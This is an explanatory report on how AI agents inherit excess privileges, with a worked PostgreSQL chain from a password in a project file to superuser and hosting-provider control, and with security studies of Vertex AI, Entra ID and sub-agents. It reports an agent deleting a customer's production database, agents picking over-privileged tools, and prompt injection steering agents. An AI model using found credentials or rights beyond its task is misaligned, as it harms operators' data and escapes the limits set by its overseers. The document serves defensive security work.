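# Inherited privileges in AI agents: how file access can become administrative control of a database

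## What authority does an AI agent act with?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that let it read files, call online services and change data. A company's systems usually require a credential before they act on an agent's request. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that a system accepts as proof of who is calling. In many deployments, the agent has no credential made for its task and instead inherits the rights of the user, software account or cloud platform it runs under. This is called privilege inheritance, and the inherited rights often go well beyond what the task requires. An agent meant to read documents may run under an account that can also rewrite a database, or it may find the database password in one of the documents.

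Standards bodies are still working out how the ordinary rules of computer access apply to AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry four separate questions: how to identify an agent, how to check that identity, how to decide what the agent may do, and how to handle authority that a person hands to it.

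### One request, followed to the database

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, Dana, who works in a retailer's logistics team, asks the company's assistant, "How many orders shipped late in October?" Dana has signed in, so at this point the chat application can identify Dana as the sender through a session, a record that ties incoming messages to Dana's account.

The application sends a user's request to the language model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and gives its arguments, for example a database query tool and a query that counts late orders. The model has no account and does not authenticate itself. The software around it reads the output and calls the tool, attaching a credential.

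The call goes to a tool server, the program that offers the tool. Many agents reach such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an agent that calls a remote, protected server to present an access token, a string that an authorisation server issues, typically after the user has approved. The token gives the tool server evidence that the request comes on behalf of somebody, in this case Dana. For a tool server that runs on the same machine as the agent and communicates with it directly, the specification instead has the software take credentials "from the environment", meaning from settings already present on the machine. These credentials need not include Dana's name. Authorisation is an optional part of the protocol.

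The tool server still has to connect to the database. It cannot forward Dana's token, because the Model Context Protocol rules forbid a server to accept or pass on tokens meant for anything but itself. In a simple set-up, it signs in with the stored username and password of a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person, here called reports_app. The database doesn't receive Dana's identity, so it checks what reports_app may do, runs the query and records reports_app in its log. If a colleague who shouldn't see orders typed the same sentence, and nothing earlier in the chain stopped it, the database would receive the same query from the same account.

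As a request passes from one system to the next, its purpose gets lost along with the identity of the person who made it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a policy that allows an agent to email one particular summary to Alice. The policy is turned into a credential that allows sending mail, and the mail service then checks only whether that credential is valid. Each system along the way verifies something, but none of them enforces the original restriction.

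### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Dana's example involved two checks: authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which determines what that caller may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew this distinction, defining authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a "principal" access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the rights, and so the one that people hold to account afterwards. In Dana's example, the database treated reports_app as the principal.

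Web services use separate error codes for the two checks, and the Model Context Protocol specification follows this convention. A server returns error 401 when the token is missing or invalid, and error 403 when the token is valid but does not cover the operation. A token's scope states which actions and resources it covers. On a request to change a file, a token with the scope "files:read" passes the first check but fails the second, which requires "files:write". The specification advises an agent acting for a user to respond to a 403 error by requesting a new token that combines the old scopes with the missing one.

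Databases usually grant rights through roles, which are named bundles of rights that an administrator assigns to accounts. An account with a read-only role can view the orders table, while one with an administrative role can delete the table, create accounts and give rights to others.

Many tool servers skip the first check. In a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, Wei and Xiong found that 40.55% exposed tools with no authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the web's standard for issuing tokens, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. Even sound checks would not have solved the whole problem in Dana's case. If reports_app holds an administrative role and the model writes a query that deletes October's orders, the database runs it because the account is genuine and the role permits the deletion.

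### Where an agent's rights come from

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses the user's session or token, so it can do what the user can do and no more. That limit can be loose, because even an ordinary employee can do a lot. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with one of the service's older, broad tokens. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can access. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools.

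Other agents run under the account of whoever built them. Suppose an accountant connects an agent to the ledger with their own login and shares the agent with the department. When a trainee asks it a question, the agent queries the ledger with the accountant's rights, and the ledger's log records the accountant as the user.

An agent that uses a shared service account, such as reports_app, doesn't act as any one person, but it has the same identity as every other program that uses the account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written with US, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns about keys that stay unchanged for long periods or that several agents share, because an intruder who steals one can act as a trusted agent. The logs then look legitimate, which delays detection.

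An agent can also have its own identity. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes identities tied to the user, identities for each agent, and short-lived identities for a single task. A separate identity lets people tell the agent's actions from a person's, but it does not by itself limit the agent's permissions. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a general-purpose agent handles many kinds of task, and a fixed set of permissions broad enough for all of them will often be too broad for any one.

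An agent can also act with the authority of any secret it can read, such as a key in a configuration file or a password that someone pasted into a support ticket. These secrets work for anyone who presents them, and most systems that accept them cannot distinguish a caller who was given the secret from one who found it. The rights they provide do not appear in a list of the agent's permissions, because nobody granted them to the agent.

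An agent can draw on several of these sources at once, and its rights add up across them.

### Effective authority minus intended authority

Security engineers judge an agent's authority by the principle of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that makes a mistake, or that someone subverts, can only do harm with the rights it has. Their second reason, which people quote less often, was that investigators have fewer programs to examine when a right may have been misused.

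Comparing an agent with this standard takes two sets. The intended authority, $I$, consists of the actions that the people responsible meant the agent to be able to take for its task. The effective authority, $E$, consists of everything that systems will in fact accept from it. Parkinson and colleagues define $E$ as the set of pairs of an operation and a resource that the agent can bring about at a given moment, "directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach". The excess authority is the difference:

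$$X = E \setminus I$$

If the user in the GitHub example can reach 50 repositories, the number in the paper's worked example, then $E$ holds roughly 2,000 combinations of a tool and a repository, $I$ holds two, and nearly all of $E$ is excess. The count is crude because it weights reading a public issue the same as overwriting private code, but it shows the scale of the excess.

The opposite difference, $I \setminus E$, contains whatever the agent should be able to do but cannot. Missing authority soon causes a task to fail and somebody complains, but excess authority produces no error message.

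Neither set is easy to write down. People seldom state $I$ in more than a sentence of instructions, and $E$ is larger than any list of direct permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difficulty with the question of whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. Answering it means checking O'Hara's access to the file, then whether O'Hara can change the file's access list, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. Agents lengthen this chain. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another party's access to it, and agents that extend their reach by influencing other agents. A reviewer who checks the permissions one at a time may find each of them harmless. Parkinson and colleagues concede a related gap in their proposal for metering an agent's authority. The component that issues credentials can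 count only those it has issued, and tools often hold others.

An agent also uses much of its excess authority without anybody deciding that it should. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, coined the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. File permissions on Unix work this way. A program asks to open a file without naming a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. Dana's query also relied on ambient authority, because the model named a table and the authority came from a connection that the tool server had opened as reports_app. Ambient authority also makes possible a confused deputy, which is a highly privileged program that someone without its privileges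 induces to use them. A password found in a file differs in that the agent has to pick it out and present it, which is a distinct step that a control could block or a log could record.

### A formal definition of escalation, and a hard case

Excess authority describes what an agent could do. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation by what it does. In their model an action is either a tool call, made up of an agent, a tool and the arguments, or a message from one agent to another. For a user's request $q$ there is a minimal set of actions $T_q$ needed to fulfil it. The system passes through a series of states $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$, and in each state every agent $a$ generates a set of actions $T_a$. Agent $a$ has escalated its privileges in state $S_i$ if

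$$\exists\, \tau_a \in T_a : \tau_a \notin T_q$$

that is, if at least one of its actions lies outside the minimal set. The arguments count as part of the action. In the authors' smart-home example, letting the owner's daughter in at the front door and letting a stranger in use the same tool with a different guest's identifier, and only the daughter's is in $T_q$.

In the older sense of the term, escalation on a Linux machine typically means that a user exploits a bug to gain the rights of another user or the administrator. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, an agent can escalate without any malfunction. An agent that deletes a table through reports_app has escalated even if the account always had that right. An agent that has full administrative rights but only counts late orders has not escalated.

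Everything then depends on $T_q$, which the authors call "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". An oracle here is an imagined source of correct answers. Some requests hardly need an oracle. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting service, that the work is finished. In GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box.

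Their next request, to summarise issue 745, is harder. The agent opens the page, finds that the issue depends on another one, and reads that too to give a complete answer. Whether the second reading is in $T_q$ depends on what the user wanted. Someone who wanted two lines on issue 745 would say no, but someone who wanted to know why the work had stalled would say yes, and would think less of an agent that stopped at the first page. Both would word the request the same way, and both versions of the task need only the tool that opens pages, so neither the wording nor the choice of tools settles the question. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for least privilege at several levels, including the visible tools, the arguments of each call and the amount of data returned. Here the disagreement is entirely about an argument, namely which page the agent may open.

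The page that mentions the second issue also steers the agent, and someone else may have written it. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. It lets an attacker direct only the rights the agent already has, so the agent's effective authority limits the damage. Training agents to ignore everything they read would not work, because they also learn from outside text how to use a tool or what a task depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful change of plan from an injection by where the text that prompted the change came from and how far the change goes.

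A second problem with $T_q$ is that the minimal set may not be unique, even when the request is perfectly clear. Wei and Xiong compare two plans for drafting a report from approved records. One does the work locally, and the other sends the records to an outside analysis service. Each can be minimal in the sense that no step is superfluous. But an agent that follows the second plan discloses records that the first would have kept in-house, even if it has only the rights the second plan requires.

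One could repair the definition by counting an action as escalation only if no reasonable plan contains it. That would clear the agent that read the second issue, but it would also excuse the needless disclosure. Alternatively, the oracle could choose the plan that requires the least authority. That would count the disclosure as escalation, but also a good deal of ordinary thoroughness. The definition works well for actions far from the request, since no sensible plan for counting late orders includes creating a database administrator. For actions closer to the request, whoever specifies $T_q$ has to decide. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed, and NCCoE is still soliciting comments through the project's page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

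To limit the scope of their work, Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. Their defence, which blocks tool calls according to fixed policies, relies on that assumption. The definition of escalation is broader, and they note that it would also cover an agent acting outside $T_q$ on its own.

### Why inherited rights matter more for an agent

Programs have long run with more rights than they need. A monthly report program might sign in to the database as an administrator even though its code contains only one query. It may go ten years without using its right to delete tables, and that right becomes dangerous only if someone alters the program or takes it over. A reviewer can also read the code and see what the program will request from the database. Phone apps work on the same principle. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the developer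 of an Android app picks permissions from a list, and that an analyst can compare them with what the code does.

An agent has no code that sets out its steps in advance. It chooses them based on the request and whatever it finds along the way, and it may choose differently next time. Wei and Xiong regard this as a break with sixty years of access control, which assumed that trusted code determines the set of requests. If an agent is given the report program's administrator account, it might use any of the account's rights on an ordinary working day. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because people rarely try them. It is much less safe to assume that an agent looking for a way around an obstacle won't try them.

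Some evidence suggests that agents choose tools with more privilege than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a less powerful tool was enough but more powerful ones were available. According to Parkinson and colleagues' summary, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. The tests were simulations with small sets of interchangeable tools, so the rates may not carry over to real deployments. A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), found that labelling tools by privilege reduced such choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models the labels mainly delayed escalation until the standard tools had failed.

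The tool between an agent and an account determines how much of the account's authority the agent inherits. A tool that runs one stored query and lets the agent fill in only the month behaves much like a conventional report program, even under an administrator's account. A tool that accepts any query the model writes lets the agent do everything the account can do. File access is hard to restrict in this way because files can contain credentials. A conventional program that looks up a server's address in a configuration file does nothing with the password on the next line, because its code doesn't refer to it, but an agent that reads the whole file also reads the password and can use it in deciding what to do next.

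## How does permission to read files become administrative rights over a database?

An agent may be able to use a password it reads in a configuration file to read more files or switch to a more powerful account. To gain administrative control of a database, it needs a file it can read that contains a credential for a database role, and a way to get from that role to one that administers the database.

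Suppose the retailer Dana works for asks a coding agent to correct its report on late orders. The company's database has 40 tables, and the report uses two of them, orders and shipments. An administrator has created a login for the agent, late_report, whose only permission is to read those two tables. The agent can also read the project folder, because the report's code is there. A configuration file in that folder contains the password for another login, shop_owner, which owns all 40 tables. The shop's software logs in as shop_owner to add and change tables whenever a new version comes out.

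The company uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database. The current version, 19, came out on 19 November (PostgreSQL, 2026). Other databases differ in the details, but most also have roles, owners and some kind of all-powerful administrator.

### From the file to a login

To use the password, the agent has to reach the database server over the network, and the server has to accept the login. According to PostgreSQL's *Role Attributes*, only a role with the login attribute can open a connection. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, the database company's copy of a PostgreSQL manual chapter, lists two more checks: whether the role has the right to connect to that database, and whether the server's connection rules allow it. The first check seldom blocks a login, because PostgreSQL gives every role the right to connect by default. The connection rules can be stricter, for example by accepting a role only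 from certain network addresses.

A password in a project folder will often pass all of these checks, since somebody probably put it there so that programs on that machine could log in. The chain can still end here, because the password may be out of date or open only a test copy filled with invented orders. If the login succeeds, though, the agent has a session as shop_owner, and the administrator's care over late_report no longer makes any difference.

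### What the owner of a table can do

The four most familiar rights on a table are to read, insert, update and delete its rows. As shop_owner, the agent has all four on each of the 40 tables, for a total of 160 rights, but the task requires only two of them.

The count of 160 is too low because it includes only four of the eight table rights listed in Crunchy Data's copy of the manual. The other four let a role empty the table in one step, link other tables to it, attach actions that run automatically when its data changes, and carry out maintenance. With these included, shop_owner has 320 rights.

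Some of an owner's powers don't appear in any such count. The right to alter or destroy a table comes with owning it, and an administrator cannot revoke that right separately. If the administrator makes the tables read-only by revoking shop_owner's rights to insert, update and delete, shop_owner can grant itself those rights again, because PostgreSQL always lets owners grant rights on their own tables. To prevent this, the administrator would have to transfer the tables to a different owner.

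A table's owner also normally bypasses row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows of a table each role may see or change. The retailer might use it to show each warehouse only its own orders. If someone switches it on for a table and writes no rules, the database hides every row from ordinary roles, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*. An owner can choose to be bound by the rules, but only the owner can switch row-level security on or off, so an agent with the owner's password could undo that choice. The rules also don't apply to emptying a whole table in one step.

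A role's name can therefore be a poor guide to its power. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes pg_read_all_data, a built-in role that can read every table but is still subject to row-level security. On a table with row-level security, it may be able to read fewer rows than a role with an ordinary name like shop_owner.

### From one role to another

PostgreSQL doesn't really distinguish between users and groups. Both are roles, and an administrator can make one role a member of another. PostgreSQL's *Role Membership* describes two ways a member can use the other role's rights. It can inherit them, so that it has them automatically from login, or it can temporarily switch to the other role and have that role's rights instead of its own. The administrator can allow or forbid each option separately for each membership.

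Inheritance and switching both work through chains of memberships, but they can stop at different points. In an example from the manual, joe is a member of admin and inherits its rights, but admin, a member of wheel, does not inherit wheel's rights. When joe logs in, the session therefore has admin's rights but not wheel's. Joe can still switch to wheel without becoming admin first, because each membership in the chain permits switching, as memberships do by default. A reviewer who logged in as joe and listed the available rights would miss wheel's rights.

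The strongest powers are easy to miss because members of a role never inherit them. To use superuser status or the right to create roles or databases, a member has to switch to the role that has it. A superuser bypasses every permission check in the database except the one on logging in.

Now suppose shop_owner is a member of shop_admin, a superuser role. Someone added the membership years ago for an upgrade and never removed it. When the agent logs in as shop_owner, it has the 160 table rights and no administrative ones. But after one switch to shop_admin, it can create and remove accounts, give them any rights, and read every other database on the same server.

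Functions offer another way to gain rights that needs no membership. A database function is a small program stored in the database, and it normally runs with the rights of whoever calls it. A function marked "security definer" instead runs with its owner's rights, as described in a manual passage that the PostgreSQL developer Robert Haas revised to point readers to safety advice. By default, the owner is whoever created the function, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*, and every role may call a new function unless someone withdraws that right. If a superuser wrote such a function to look up a customer's address, late_report might be able to use it despite having no rights on the customer table. Developers often write these functions to narrow access, since the caller gets one fixed operation instead of a whole table, but this works only if the function does nothing beyond what its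 author intended.

### Files on the database server

File access can also lead to administrative rights from inside the database. PostgreSQL has three predefined roles, one each for reading files, writing files and running programs on the server itself. An administrator can use them to give a trusted role this access without making it a superuser.

PostgreSQL's documentation warns that these three roles bypass all of the database's permission checks when they access files directly, and that someone could use them to gain superuser-level access. This is possible because the tables and the settings that control who may log in are files on the server's disk, and the roles act on those files as the operating-system account that runs the database. The database checks a role's table rights when a query arrives, but direct file access bypasses that check. In a list of an account's rights, "read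 server files" might look milder than "delete rows from orders", but it can be far more powerful.

A superuser can do all of this too. In the retailer's case, the agent, now acting as shop_admin, could read whatever the database's operating-system account can read. Suppose this includes a backup script's settings, which contain a token for the company's account with its hosting provider.

Many managed database services don't give customers true superuser status, which may block this route. The agent may still find the hosting token elsewhere, including in the project folder where it started.

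### Why a hosting token can outrank database permissions

A hosting provider runs the machines and disks underneath a database, and its customers control them through a management interface. A token for that interface can destroy data that no database role available to the agent could touch, even though the token is not a database credential and corresponds to no PostgreSQL role. PostgreSQL checks a role's rights when the role sends a query. If someone tells the provider to delete the storage volume, the disk that holds the database's files, PostgreSQL receives no query to check. The retailer would lose its orders table even if it had forbidden every role to delete from it.

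A management token's scope determines what it can control. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the options at Railway, a hosting company. The broadest tokens cover everything in a customer's account, across all of its workspaces. Narrower tokens cover one workspace or one project, and a customer can limit a project token to a single environment, such as a test copy of the system. Outside applications can also obtain permissions that a user has approved individually. An agent used one of the broadest tokens, stored on a user's machine, to delete the production database of PocketOS, a Railway customer.

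The harm from a deletion depends on the backups, which a management token may also give access to. The agent used an older route through Railway's interface, where deleting the volume also triggered linked deletions, and the customer's backups appeared to be gone. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and the company recovered the data. A customer whose only backups are accessible with the same token as the database has much less protection than the number of backups suggests.

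People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but a program that called the management interface deleted it immediately and permanently. Railway responded by extending the 48-hour delay to the interface and delaying the deletion of backups too. This gives people time to reverse a deletion if somebody notices it within two days. It doesn't reduce an agent's authority, because the same token can still order the same deletion.

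A management token can also give access to the database itself. Hosting providers let customers store settings for their programs, called variables, which often include a database password. On Railway, an administrator can restrict an environment, which hides its variables from non-administrator members. In an unrestricted environment, a token that can read the variables may provide a database login as well as control of the disk.

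shop_owner can still do things that a token limited to deleting volumes can't, such as quietly changing the price on one order. An agent that has both can do both, so working out what it can do requires the database's list of permissions as well as the provider's.

### Calculating effective authority

The agent's effective authority, $E$, consists of its direct rights and the rights of every credential it can read, including credentials it can read only by using others.

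Call the direct rights $R_0$. For any set of rights $R$, let $C(R)$ be the credentials that an agent with those rights can read. Let $A(c)$ be everything that credential $c$ allows, including the rights of any role that it can switch to. Each round then produces a new set:

$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \bigcup_{c \in C(R_k)} A(c)$$

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing, so that $R_{k+1} = R_k$, and $E$ is the set $R_k$. It must stop eventually because rights are only added and the number of credentials is finite. The order in which the agent finds the credentials doesn't affect the result.

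Here is the calculation for the retailer's agent. The last column counts only the rights to read, insert, update and delete.

| Round | What the agent can newly use | What this adds | Table rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Its own login, late_report, and the project folder | Reading orders and shipments | 2 |
| 1 | The password of shop_owner | The four rights on all 40 tables, and the powers of an owner | 160 |
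| 1, after switching role | The superuser role shop_admin | Control of the whole database server, including its files | 160 |
| 2 | The hosting token in the backup script's settings | Control of the machines and disks in the hosting account | 160 |
| 3 | Nothing new | Nothing | 160 |

The agent needs two table rights, but after the first login it can reach 160, which is 158 more than it needs and 80 times as many. The count stays at 160 even when the agent later gains the power to delete the database and the disk under it. Counting table rights is a reasonable way to compare two ordinary roles, but it captures very little of what a superuser or the holder of a hosting token can do. To assess those, one would have to list the worst things the holder could do.

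Real chains can have more rounds. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also moved from one credential to another.

The formula adds rights together, although switching roles in PostgreSQL replaces one set with another. The answer is the same because the agent can switch back or open a second connection, so it can use the rights of both roles during a task.

Instructions in the prompt don't reduce $E$ either. If the retailer instructs the agent to stay out of the payroll table, the agent may well obey, but if it doesn't, the database will still accept the query. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park got a test agent to retrieve data from tables that were protected only by its prompts.

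The calculation is likely to underestimate an agent's privileges. Nobody has a complete list of the files that contain credentials, and a search for text that looks like a password will miss some. Working out $A(c)$ requires checking the system that issued the credential. For PostgreSQL, this means following every role membership that permits switching roles and every function that runs with its owner's rights. An agent with superuser rights can also create a new login or change the password of an existing one, so a thorough calculation would count the credentials an agent can make as well as those it can read.

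$E$ can also be too high if a credential no longer works. The only sure way to find out is to try the credential, which a reviewer may not want to do with the owner's password on a live database. $E$ also doesn't measure how likely an agent correcting a report is to log in as shop_owner or delete anything.

### A flaw, a misconfigured role or a misused password

Suppose the retailer finds that an agent has deleted the orders table. The cause could be a flaw in the database software, a role with unintended rights, or a valid password that the agent was not meant to have, and each requires a different remedy.

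The first check is whether the database's documented rules allowed the role to delete the table. If they did not, the software has a flaw, such as a bug that let late_report, which can only read two tables, act as a superuser. The remedy is to install a corrected version. PostgreSQL bugs are fixed in minor releases such as version 18.7, which PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) date to 12 November. An update would not prevent the chain in the retailer's example, because every step follows PostgreSQL's rules as designed.

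If the rules allowed the deletion but the company didn't want that role to be able to do it, the role is misconfigured. Such mistakes can be hard to see. PostgreSQL tables have no row-level rules by default, so an application can work well in testing while every user can read every other user's rows. Naryzhnykh (2026), in *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security*, describes checking and repairing the protections in applications that people built with AI tools such as Lovable, Bolt and v0. The demonstration uses a made-up application with rules modelled on what Lovable and Bolt generate, so it doesn't show how common the mistakes are. Fixing a misconfigured role means correcting the grant, the membership or the row-level rule, then logging in as that role to check that the change worked.

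The remaining possibility is that the company did want the role to have this power, but for the shop's software rather than the agent. The software needs shop_owner's rights to change tables, so taking them away would stop the agent but also break the next release. The remedy is to change the password and keep the new one where the agent can't read it. Deleting the old password from the file is not enough, since it would still work for anyone who had a copy. This case is also the hardest to recognise afterwards, because the database log looks legitimate. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the network address or the time of day, to tell the agent from the shop's software.

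More than one of these can apply at once. Railway's interface worked as designed when it accepted the PocketOS deletion, and the token was valid. But Abdelwahab also acknowledges that the token had more access than the work required, which is a configuration problem. The retailer has the same combination. The password in the project folder is a valid credential that the wrong program can read, and shop_owner's ability to become a superuser is a mistake because nobody there still wants it. Ending that membership would reduce the agent's access from control of the whole server to the 160 table rights and an owner's powers. Changing the password and keeping the new one out of the folder would return the agent to two table rights.

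## Why do agents start with more rights than their task needs?

The retailer's administrator gave the coding agent a narrow login, but a password in a file gave it broader access. Many other agents have excess rights before they open any file, because of choices a platform or developer made during set-up. An agent may run under the platform's default account, the login of the person who built it, or a service account that many people share. If it creates further agents to help, it may pass all its rights on to them.

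### The account that comes with the platform

A cloud platform that hosts agents has to run them under some account. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and hosting AI systems, uses a "service agent" by default. This is a service account, not an AI agent, and Google manages it so that one of its services can use a customer's resources. *Double Agents*, a 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined how much this account could access.

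The researchers used Google's development kit to build an AI agent with a tool designed to reveal the credentials the agent ran under, then deployed the agent on Vertex AI. Each time someone called the agent, the tool sent a request to the metadata service, where programs on a Google machine can look up information about that machine. The response included the service agent's access token, which the researchers then used without going through the AI agent.

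The token gave read access to every file in the customer project's storage buckets. Buckets are containers for files, and companies often use them for backups and exported data. Suppose the retailer has 30 buckets and deploys an agent to summarise the product reviews in one of them. Under the default account, the agent can read all 30. If one of the other 29 holds a configuration file with a database password, this agent has the same starting point as the coding agent with its project folder.

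Unit 42 titled this part of the study "From Agent to Storage Admin", which overstates the result. The storage permissions it reports allow listing and reading, so an intruder could copy the retailer's data but not delete it.

The token also let the researchers download private software images that Google uses to run agents and that an ordinary customer account could not open. They could see the names of other restricted images, and they read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent. One of those files mentioned another restricted bucket, but the token did not open it.

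The token's scopes were also broad, covering Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. Google requires a separate permission for those services, which the default account lacked, so no one's email was exposed. But if an administrator later granted that permission, the scopes would not limit it.

The researchers wrote their agent to reveal its credentials, so the study shows what the default account allowed but doesn't measure how often attackers obtain its token. A real attacker would have to take over a customer's agent or persuade the customer to deploy a malicious one. Unit 42 considers the second route plausible because developers share ready-made agents.

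After the researchers reported their findings, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It recommended that customers replace the default account with their own service account, holding only the permissions the agent needs. Google also changed the development kit's deployment process, so the researchers' code may no longer work, and confirmed that other controls stop the service agent from altering production images. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default account's permissions. The recommended fix therefore depends on each customer finding the advice and working out which permissions its agent needs. The same team had reported in 2024 that custom training jobs on Vertex AI could also give access to more of a customer's project than intended.

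### A role that reached further than its description

A company can avoid default accounts by giving each agent its own identity, but then somebody needs the right to manage those identities. Microsoft offers agent identities in Entra ID, its directory of an organisation's users and programs. It created a role for managing them, called Agent ID Administrator, which its documentation described as limited to agent-related objects.

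*Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the identity-security company Silverfort, describes how someone with the Agent ID Administrator role could take over the identities of applications that had nothing to do with agents. In Entra ID, an application logs in and holds rights through an identity called a service principal. Someone with the role could become the owner of an application's service principal, add a new credential and log in as the application. In Silverfort's demonstration, the application held the Global Administrator role, so a test user who was only supposed to manage agents gained administrative control of the directory.

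Silverfort suspects that the cause was how Microsoft built agent identities. They are a special kind of service principal, and the permission to change their owners apparently also applied to ordinary service principals. Microsoft's documentation described the role as privileged, but the Entra ID interface did not mark it that way, so administrators might have assigned it less carefully.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and confirmed on 9 April that the fix had reached all customers. The role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents.

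Customers could hardly have avoided this by configuring the role more carefully, because an administrator who read the documentation and assigned the role for its stated purpose would still have granted far more access than intended. They would have discovered the extra access only by trying actions that the documentation said the role did not allow.

### The builder's login and the shared account

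When developers are building an agent, the one login that already works is usually their own. Skverer, a researcher at the identity-security company Astrix, writes in *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* (2025) that the company sees agents inheriting their owners' privileges in real environments, but gives no count.

Testing is unlikely to reveal that an agent has more rights than it needs. If the agent only needs to read late orders but runs with the developer's right to change every table, every test succeeds, partly because the database never refuses a request. Once the developer shares the agent, colleagues can use the developer's rights through it, just as the trainee used the accountant's rights through the ledger agent.

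The agent's rights then change with the developer's job. A promotion may give the agent access to more systems without anyone changing the agent. If the developer leaves, closing the account would break the agent, so the company has a reason to keep it open.

A service account avoids depending on one person, but an account that serves many people must have every right that any of them needs. Suppose Dana and two other users, a buyer and an accountant, each need six tables. All three need the same two tables, and each needs four that the others don't. The shared account must then have access to 14 tables, so each person can use the agent to reach eight tables that they could not open themselves.

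If $R_i$ is the set of rights that user $i$ should have, the shared account needs the union of these sets:

$$R_{\text{shared}} = R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n$$

When the agent answers Dana privately, it should use only Dana's six tables. When it posts an answer in a channel that all three users read, it should use only the two tables they have in common, which are the intersection of their rights. Adding users can enlarge the union and shrink the intersection, but never the reverse. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization* describes agents that act for several users but can't enforce the intersection. The database can't enforce it either if it receives only the shared account's identity.

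Tool servers can combine rights in a similar way. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent that authenticates to an MCP server implicitly gets access to every tool on it, because the server doesn't check credentials separately for each tool. A server can still check a token's scope on every call, but only if its developers built that check. Without it, an agent that connects to look up an order may also be able to issue a refund.

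Individual tools can also have too much access. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a tool for the sales database Salesforce that can retrieve any record when it needs only sales opportunities.

### Rights passed on to sub-agents

An agent with a large task often creates sub-agents to work on parts of it. Each part usually needs fewer rights than the whole, so the creation of a sub-agent is a natural point to reduce rights. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI did this.

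Li and colleagues ran each of three products in three permission modes, five times per mode, and checked whether a sub-agent could write a file outside the project folder. In all 45 runs, it could do so exactly when the agent that created it could, so sub-agents neither gained nor lost this right. The test covered only one kind of right and used the same language model throughout. Five runs per combination also leave room for exceptions, since even a result of five out of five gives a lower bound of only 57% on the underlying rate.

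*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) found that, by default, OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, gives its sub-agents every tool except four that manage sessions. The sub-agents can therefore run shell commands, work with files, browse the web and use any installed plugins. OpenClaw also gives them the parent agent's login profiles as a fallback.

A sub-agent may receive its parent's tool settings and chat history, including any passwords in that history. Giving the sub-agent fewer tools may not help much if it can still use the shell. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but a shell command could still write there.

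Agents can work without inheriting so many rights. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that sub-agents in OpenCode inherit only the parent agent's prohibitions. If the parent is barred from editing the payroll folder, so is the sub-agent, but the sub-agent doesn't automatically get the parent's permission to edit the orders folder. OpenCode's sub-agents also can't create further sub-agents unless someone enables this.

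Choosing narrower rights for each sub-agent takes work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that a sub-agent should receive only the tools and data its own task needs, but notes that the parent agent may create that task while running. A developer therefore can't list every possible sub-agent in advance and assign each one a fixed role, and passing on all of the parent's rights avoids having to choose.

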